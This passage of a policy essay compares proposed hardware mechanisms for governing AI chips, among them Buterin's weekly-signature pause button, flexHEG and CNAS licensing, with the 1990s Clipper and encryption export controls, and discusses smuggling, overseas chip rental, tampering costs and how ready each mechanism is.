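He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intent. Until the hardware is proven, somebody will have to inspect it periodically, and inspectors need a list of owners and addresses. To forbid harmful updates, engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a computer to recognise them, then write that definition into firmware that nobody could correct later. Even if they managed it, the people with power over the rules might refuse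 to limit their own power. He and his co-authors conclude that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original is to use the device for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to leave out forced updates.

They acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule. They also say that a device limited to verification would give states no new coercive power. This claim is only partly convincing. As they recognise, a government could order owners to produce the proofs. Cheap, reliable proofs would make it practical to enforce rules that nobody could enforce before.

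### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin bases his proposal on the belief that technology should make defence easier without handing power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that if dangerous AI might be only about five years away, he would first support making people liable for the damage their AI systems cause. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years, to give people time to prepare.

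His essay does not mention Clipper, but the mechanism he sketches avoids several of its faults:

1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware. Consumer devices are exempt.
2. Each week, three major international bodies sign a permission for the hardware to keep running. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip checks for all three signatures. If any is missing, the hardware stops.

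The permission, which might amount to "AI hardware may run this week", does not name a device. Once the three signatures exist, anyone can copy them to any machine, so the signers have no practical way to authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin adds that the chip could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record. Without that proof, the signers could announce a worldwide halt and privately send the signatures to a favoured army.

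He wants this property largely because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that safety laws exempt them by default. A signature that works on every device makes such exemptions difficult, unlike an order to shut down, which can include them. He also prefers this approach to export controls, which rest on the idea that "we trust our side, but not the other side".

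The scheme has a narrow purpose and reveals nothing about what a chip computes or where it is. Buterin expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage anyone from extending it to laptops. He still supported the idea in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. Buterin replied that policymakers should build a "pause button" for emergencies instead of slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

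Buterin's proposal is weaker on the end date. He calls the pause a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, but he sets no date after which the hardware would stop needing signatures. If the three bodies dissolved, every machine would stop within about a week and stay off. A real end date would require chips that run without signatures once it passes.

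| Condition | CNAS licence | FlexHEG | Buterin's signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public design | Not a central requirement | Yes, fully open source | Not specified |
| No single holder | No, one manufacturer or regulator | Depends on who sets the rules | Yes, three bodies |
| Cannot single out a user | No | Yes with common rules, no with licences | Yes |
| No access to content | Yes | Yes, if the owner shares only summary claims | Yes |
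| Narrow purpose | No, officials could add rules | No, it is flexible by design | Mostly, it can only stop industrial hardware |
| End date | Licences expire, but the requirement does not | Yes for binding commitments | Only for the pause itself |

### What splitting the power does

Clipper's designers also split power. Both escrow agencies had to hand over their parts of the key before the police could listen, so one honest agency was enough to protect a suspect, and adding more agencies would have made abuse harder. Buterin's scheme requires all three bodies to sign before the world's AI hardware can run, so one dishonest or careless body is enough to stop it, and adding more signers would make a wrongful shutdown more likely.

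Suppose that each of the three bodies has a 1% chance in a given year of wrongly withholding its signature, through error, sabotage or politics, and that these chances are independent. The probability of a wrongful shutdown is then

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%.

If the hardware needed only two of the three signatures, at least two bodies would have to withhold theirs to cause a shutdown, and the probability would fall to about 0.03%. But the button would also be less dependable in a real emergency. If each body had an even chance of withholding its signature, the hardware would stop 50% of the time, compared with 87.5% under the stricter rule, which Buterin chose.

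Users are protected because a shutdown would do widespread harm that everyone would notice. An agency that released Ray's device key harmed only Ray and the people he called, and they might never find out. A body that withholds its signature, by contrast, stops machines in every country, including those of its own friends and funders, and everybody knows within a week. The signers therefore have a strong reason not to act for petty or corrupt motives. The prospect of such harm does little to deter an outside attacker who wants to cause as much disruption as possible, or a government that has few AI chips and would gain from halting everyone else's.

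The plan with the most widely separated signers is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's central safeguard, in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and its chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. If China detected a US violation of the deal, it could stop sending the messages. Washington and Beijing are about as independent of each other as two signers can be, whereas NIST and the Treasury, Clipper's escrow agents, worked for the same president.

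Independent governments may still collude, because even rivals can agree on how to treat their own citizens. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing its rules to those for medicines such as Xanax, whose makers must register and accept inspections. He argues that such rules have not produced a police state. But he concedes that a government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new open-weight models, and skip the parts that spread it, such as a duty to publish algorithms. A defender of the plan also accepts, in a discussion of the LessWrong critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, that the two countries could start with the plan and then switch to a more authoritarian version.

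One of the signers might also leave. Petrie and colleagues note that any state able to make chips could gradually quit an agreement by producing ones without the mechanism. They used a simple game-theory model to estimate when leaving would be irrational. In their borderline case, a state that defects has a 75% chance of winning the race, an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, the expected value of defecting is roughly

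0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01,

almost exactly the value of staying, which is 1. A higher risk of catastrophe or quicker detection would favour staying. The result depends heavily on beliefs that nobody can measure, and a government that thought catastrophe unlikely, or victory far more valuable, would have good reason to leave.

### Rules that change by update

An update that can fix a flaw in one of these mechanisms can also add a new rule, as with location checks. A single update could make a mechanism that accepts only signatures valid for every device also accept signatures meant for a specific device. Buterin does not explain how his trusted chip would handle this.

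The choice is clearest in the flexHEG design. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months or block the chip from working. That would close security holes quickly, but it would also let whoever signs the firmware stop a chip or rewrite its rules, unless the update process itself prevented this. Requiring signatures from several states would make a bad rule harder to pass, and publishing the code would let outsiders see it in advance. Neither safeguard would let an owner refuse the rule and keep using the chip.

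Devices could instead let their owners refuse updates, with verification to show other parties which version each device runs. An owner who refused might lose customers or face an inspection, but the chip would keep working. This is a real concession to decentralists, and it has a drawback for supporters, because an owner who wants to cheat could keep a version with a known flaw.

### Tampering by a state

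All three mechanisms also have to keep working when the people who have the chips try to defeat them. Rohlf (2024) compares such controls to digital rights management, which film and music companies use to prevent copying. He doubts that hardware defences would hold against a state that can buy and study large numbers of the devices, and he thinks an implementation would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value.

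Rohlf's most useful point is about how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If a state spent $10 million finding a flaw that works on every device, and used it on 100,000 chips, the attack would cost $100 per chip, which is trivial beside the price of the chips. If each chip instead needed $20,000 of separate laboratory work, breaking all 100,000 would cost $2 billion. A breakable design can therefore still be useful, as long as breaking one chip does not help with the next.

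Supporters mostly accept that the protection does not exist yet. CNAS would begin with enclosures that visibly show tampering, along with occasional inspections. It also suggests a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of existing chips, which would be a large improvement on Clipper. Petrie and colleagues expect that strong physical security could take several years, and would back it up with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

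Buterin's plan, by contrast, can tolerate some cheating because it aims to stop only 90 to 99% of computing power. How much depends on who cheats. The pause would still work if the remaining 1 to 10% were scattered among small companies, but if most of it belonged to one army that had secretly disabled the mechanism, that army would gain an enormous lead over everyone who obeyed.

One critic told Buterin that the idea was naive without military enforcement, which the critic said would not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult, according to Coinlive. His reply is fair, but it doesn't explain why governments would accept a button that stops their own machines.

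Some opponents of AI regulation see the difficulty as political rather than technical. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, published in the newsletter From the New World, which favours faster AI development, agrees that hardware is easy to restrict. Its writer thinks a compromise with people worried about AI risk makes sense in an ideal world but not in practical legislative politics. The Chip Security Act, the bill now closest to becoming law, gives that view some support. Its June text doesn't require a public design, and it lets one department choose the mechanism and treat companies differently.

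## Where AI chips differ from encryption, and whether a limit can hold

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that controls can limit a technology even after knowledge of it spreads, so the lesson people often take from the crypto wars, that controls fail because knowledge spreads, is incomplete. The United States tried to keep its bomb designs secret, but lost its monopoly when the Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. President Kennedy later predicted that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have, and one of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. Building a bomb takes fissile material as well as knowledge, and governments could track and restrict that material.

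Encryption needed no scarce hardware, so anyone with an ordinary computer and a copy of PGP could use it. Whether a limit on AI chips can last therefore depends less on keeping research secret than on whether people who know how to train a powerful model still need scarce hardware to do it.

### A program and a machine

Export limits on AI chips can achieve something even when enforcement is poor, because a smuggled chip can't be copied. If officials stop 99 of every 100 smuggled chips, the buyer gets only one. This was never true of limits on free software, since a single copy of PGP sent abroad could have supplied everybody.

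Few factories can make AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants made chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers mean newer technology). Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made chips below 7 nanometres, and TSMC dominated. In 1999, by contrast, researchers counted hundreds of foreign encryption products, and a competent programmer could write another.

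Demand for AI chips also differs from demand for longer encryption keys. A 128-bit key is already far too long to find by brute-force search and takes very little computation to use, so hardly anyone needs a longer one. AI developers still need more computation. The amount used to train leading models grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, and a company limited to last year's supply of chips falls behind its rivals.

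The key-length limit also made the people it applied to less secure, because 40-bit browser encryption put their messages at risk. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chip has less computing power, but its older chips are as secure as before. Limiting sales also avoids the security flaws that a control built into the chip could introduce.

### Chinese substitutes

The main alternative to an American AI chip is a Chinese one, and the switch is well under way in China. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told the Associated Press Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) cites IDC figures for the country's data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28%. Chinese suppliers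 together had passed half the market by July, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

Forecasters expect this to continue. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes expectations that the two companies will greatly expand their share of the AI server market. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware go further and expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90% of the country's market (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

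American policy contributed to the change. The controls held up sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and by the time President Trump agreed to allow the sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy from domestic suppliers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theory model in which very strict controls speed up the growth of a rival's own industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue. China had wanted its own chip industry for years, though, so nobody can say how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused.

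Huawei's market share in China makes its chips look closer to Nvidia's than they are, because the United States forbids the sale of Nvidia's best chips there. Nvidia still leads in chips for training the most advanced models. Foreign encryption in 1999, by contrast, was about as good as American encryption. The German company Brokat could also supply another bank by copying a file, while Huawei has to manufacture every chip it sells.

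Experts disagree about how far behind China's factories are. Some say they are generations behind, particularly in the machines that print the finest circuits, while others say Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. The market figures cover only China, so they do not show that a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil could buy plenty of good Chinese chips, which would weaken American limits much more.

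### Who pays, and what people fear

Clipper was meant for ordinary telephones, and the 40-bit export limit weakened encryption in browsers worldwide. Rules on AI chips fall mainly on data-centre operators, cloud companies and their suppliers. Most people will never own one of these chips, so they have less reason to object than they had in the 1990s, but the companies that do object can afford a long fight.

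Much of the burden of chip export controls falls on foreign companies. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The encryption rules made a similar exception for the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Such exemptions reduce opposition in the United States but give foreign companies a reason to look for another supplier.

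In the 1990s officials feared losing wiretaps and foreign intelligence. Vermeer thinks those risks were probably smaller than the ones people now associate with AI, which range from military advantage to human extinction. A greater danger could justify a stricter limit, but only if enough people believe the danger is real.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree mainly about China. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Republican chairman Tim Scott said members were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said she had met no American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. In 1999 most House members had co-sponsored a bill to loosen encryption controls, whereas in March 2026 a House committee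 unanimously approved the Chip Security Act.

Warren also wants to rein in AI development at home, but the consensus is about keeping chips out of China. There is much less support for limiting how large a model an American company may train.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Mostly software, which people could copy for free | Machines that a factory has to make |
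| Makers | Hundreds of companies, and individuals such as Zimmermann | Very few at the leading edge |
| Users | Potentially anyone with a computer or telephone | Mainly data-centre operators |
| Foreign substitutes | Widely available and about as good | Growing fast in China, but behind for training the largest models |
| Who bears the cost | Ordinary users and American exporters | Data centres, foreign buyers and chip makers |
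| Main fear | Loss of wiretaps and intelligence | Chinese military use and, for some people, catastrophe |

### Encryption beside three other technologies

Vermeer's 2024 RAND study compares AI with four earlier technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from how governments had handled them. The table lists some of the features he considers most relevant.

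| Technology | Serious security or safety risks? | Hard to enter the field? | Physical assets a government can control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks the encryption rules worked for a while, even though governments had nothing physical to control. After the NSA's warning about the IEEE symposium led to hearings in Congress, the agency began to discuss the problem in public. In 1979 it joined the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education in talks with academics. They accepted some national security review of cryptography research as legitimate and agreed on its limits. The agreement broke down as commercial use grew and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

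Vermeer's warning about controlling things that people can copy mostly doesn't apply to chips. But he also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, because he considers a competitive economy part of national security. That warning applies to chips quite strongly. Huang made a similar argument when he said the country should protect itself and "maximize our exports" at the same time.

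If dangerous AI became easy to build, Vermeer would use genetic engineering, rather than encryption, as the model for governing it. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety restrictions under which the work could resume. Their cooperation depended on the group being small and sharing a view of the risks. A 2023 public letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signers ignored it, so the model may not help much with AI.

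*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and it gives some idea of how far to trust historical comparisons. It does not examine encryption, but most of its points about method apply equally well to Clipper.

Its main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot. It can supply concepts, warn against earlier mistakes or make an ambitious proposal seem worth discussing. Copying a policy from one field to another requires a much closer match. Researchers also can't check what would have followed from a different decision, and AI changes so quickly that the best comparison may be out of date before they finish studying it.

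Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and drew recommendations from it. People who think the analogy is worthless rarely write such papers, so the review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of whether it is right. On this view, Clipper offers good warnings about secret designs and concentrated power but is a poor basis for predicting that limits on chips will fail.

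### Limits that age

Chips could nonetheless prove as hard to control as encryption did. Manufacturers design products to fit the performance limits in the export rules. After the first rules of October 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips in China with slower connections between them. New rules a year later covered those chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them, though this takes more money and electricity.

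Better training methods also weaken the limits, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. If, for illustration, the amount halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,000 in five years, even if chips did not improve. No fixed limit could keep that model out of reach for long. A limit could still keep a rival behind the leading developers, who would also have the better methods, and more chips to run them on.

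Limits on AI chips can keep helping the United States stay ahead of China as the technology improves. But they can only delay the development of a model that could help make a biological weapon, as the 40-bit limit delayed the spread of strong encryption.

### Smuggling

At the December hearing Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China. He also defended Nvidia's compliance, saying he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

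Senators asked about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had raised concerns because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". When Warren accused him of misleading the public by saying there was no evidence of diversion, he replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but Mollman reports no estimate from Huang of how many chips are involved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a 2025 paper by the researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote that most assessments considered diversion "relatively small and insignificant" and judged the controls mostly successful. Huang's admission does not disprove that, but it makes earlier reassurances less convincing, since Nvidia was better placed than most to notice smuggling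 and still denied having evidence of it.

In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's inspections raised enough suspicion to end the sales, but they could not establish what was in the boxes.

### Renting the chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on American chips in another country instead of smuggling them. Scott told the hearing about reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. There was no good equivalent in the 1990s, when a foreigner who wanted strong encryption got a copy of it.

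The Commerce Department's rule on data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this gap. It applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, including subsidiaries based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. It therefore covers rentals far smaller than the largest training runs need. Operators have to count linked data centres together, and operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

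BIS issued the rule but says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. As with encryption, the office that grants the licences did not decide policy alone.

Enforcement will depend on what exporters and cloud companies know about their customers. A location check would not help much with rented chips, because they stay where they are supposed to be. But a data centre that rents out hundreds of advanced chips has contracts, invoices and a large electricity bill, so investigators have far more evidence than they had when someone downloaded PGP.

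The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's export controls on model weights, which officials had already stopped enforcing. Washington thus tightened its control of hardware while dropping a rule on weights. Vermeer's reading of the 1990s broadly supports this approach, which also avoids a dispute about whether weights are speech.

### Training in many places, and models anyone can download

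Developers normally train a large model in one place, or a few, because the chips exchange data constantly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on newer methods that cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, using ordinary internet connections.

Nobody yet knows whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. A developer who spreads ten thousand chips across fifty buildings still has to buy all of them, so export controls would keep much of their force. The methods would weaken inspections more, because inspectors could no longer look for a few enormous sites. The paper warns that the largest training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

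Open-weight models are the closest parallel to PGP. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models, and no government can recall one after its release. A limit on chips may delay the first model with a dangerous ability, but if a developer publishes the weights of a similar model a few months later, others can use it without repeating the training. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it.

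Chips would still limit how many copies of a model someone could run. A government that wanted to use a model for millions of tasks at once would need many chips, while a small group seeking help with one attack might need very few. Chip limits are therefore much better suited to restraining large states and companies than to stopping small groups.

### What engineers can build, and by when

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) examines 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. The paper sorts them into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because simple versions are easier to build than secure ones.

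| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, monitoring of electricity use, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Secure counters of a chip's computation, proof of how someone trained a model, off-switches |
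| Speculative | Only a concept | Several parties jointly approving a training run |

A government can do a lot to regulate companies on its own territory with the methods in the first two rows. Rival countries checking each other's compliance with a treaty need stronger evidence, and most of the methods that would provide it are in the third row. The paper therefore concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

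Site inspections are an important exception because they are ready now, and the paper describes them as a core part of any treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines inspections with cameras, satellite images and records of nuclear material. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, but a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and is difficult to hide. Two governments could begin with inspectors and add better hardware later.

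The paper also borrows a security standard from the IAEA that requires tampering to leave evidence an inspector can find, but doesn't require it to be impossible. Clipper's designers needed a higher standard because nobody was going to inspect the telephones.

These ratings come from one author's reading of published work, not from tests or a panel of experts, and secret research could be further along. The low ratings are still believable, because nobody had publicly demonstrated a working version of several of the mechanisms.

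Timing is the larger problem. CNAS allowed 18 months to 4 years for development, and the paper adds another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If work had started when the paper came out, the new chips would have been widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. The paper estimates that the concentration of manufacturing that makes such rules enforceable could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. These dates are rough, but they leave little room for delay.

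### Which differences will last

The most durable difference is that chips, unlike encryption software, cannot be copied for free. Even if China builds excellent factories, every additional chip will take materials, equipment and time, so intercepting a shipment will reduce somebody's supply. Also, unlike limits on encryption, withholding chips does not make anyone's messages easier to read. Both differences will remain under any plausible change in the industry.

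The need for very large numbers of chips is less certain. It has held throughout the recent growth of AI, but it is an observation about current methods, which could change. If the need weakened, the burden of chip rules would also spread from a few big data centres to universities, small companies and eventually people with ordinary computers. Opposition would then look much more like the opposition to Clipper.

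American control over the supply is the least secure advantage, because it depends on a handful of companies in friendly countries staying well ahead, and China is spending heavily to catch up. A treaty might outlast this lead, because it would rest on the consent of the countries that make chips. But Hatz's review includes a discouraging precedent, the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a chip agreement the same way if Washington offered one only when its lead was about to disappear.

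American export limits can probably slow China's access to computing power for some years, even with a good deal of smuggling. They cannot stop a model from spreading once someone has published it. The limits would become much harder to maintain if Chinese companies could export large numbers of chips good enough for training. Foreign customers who disliked American conditions could then buy elsewhere, as German banks did when they chose Brokat's encryption.
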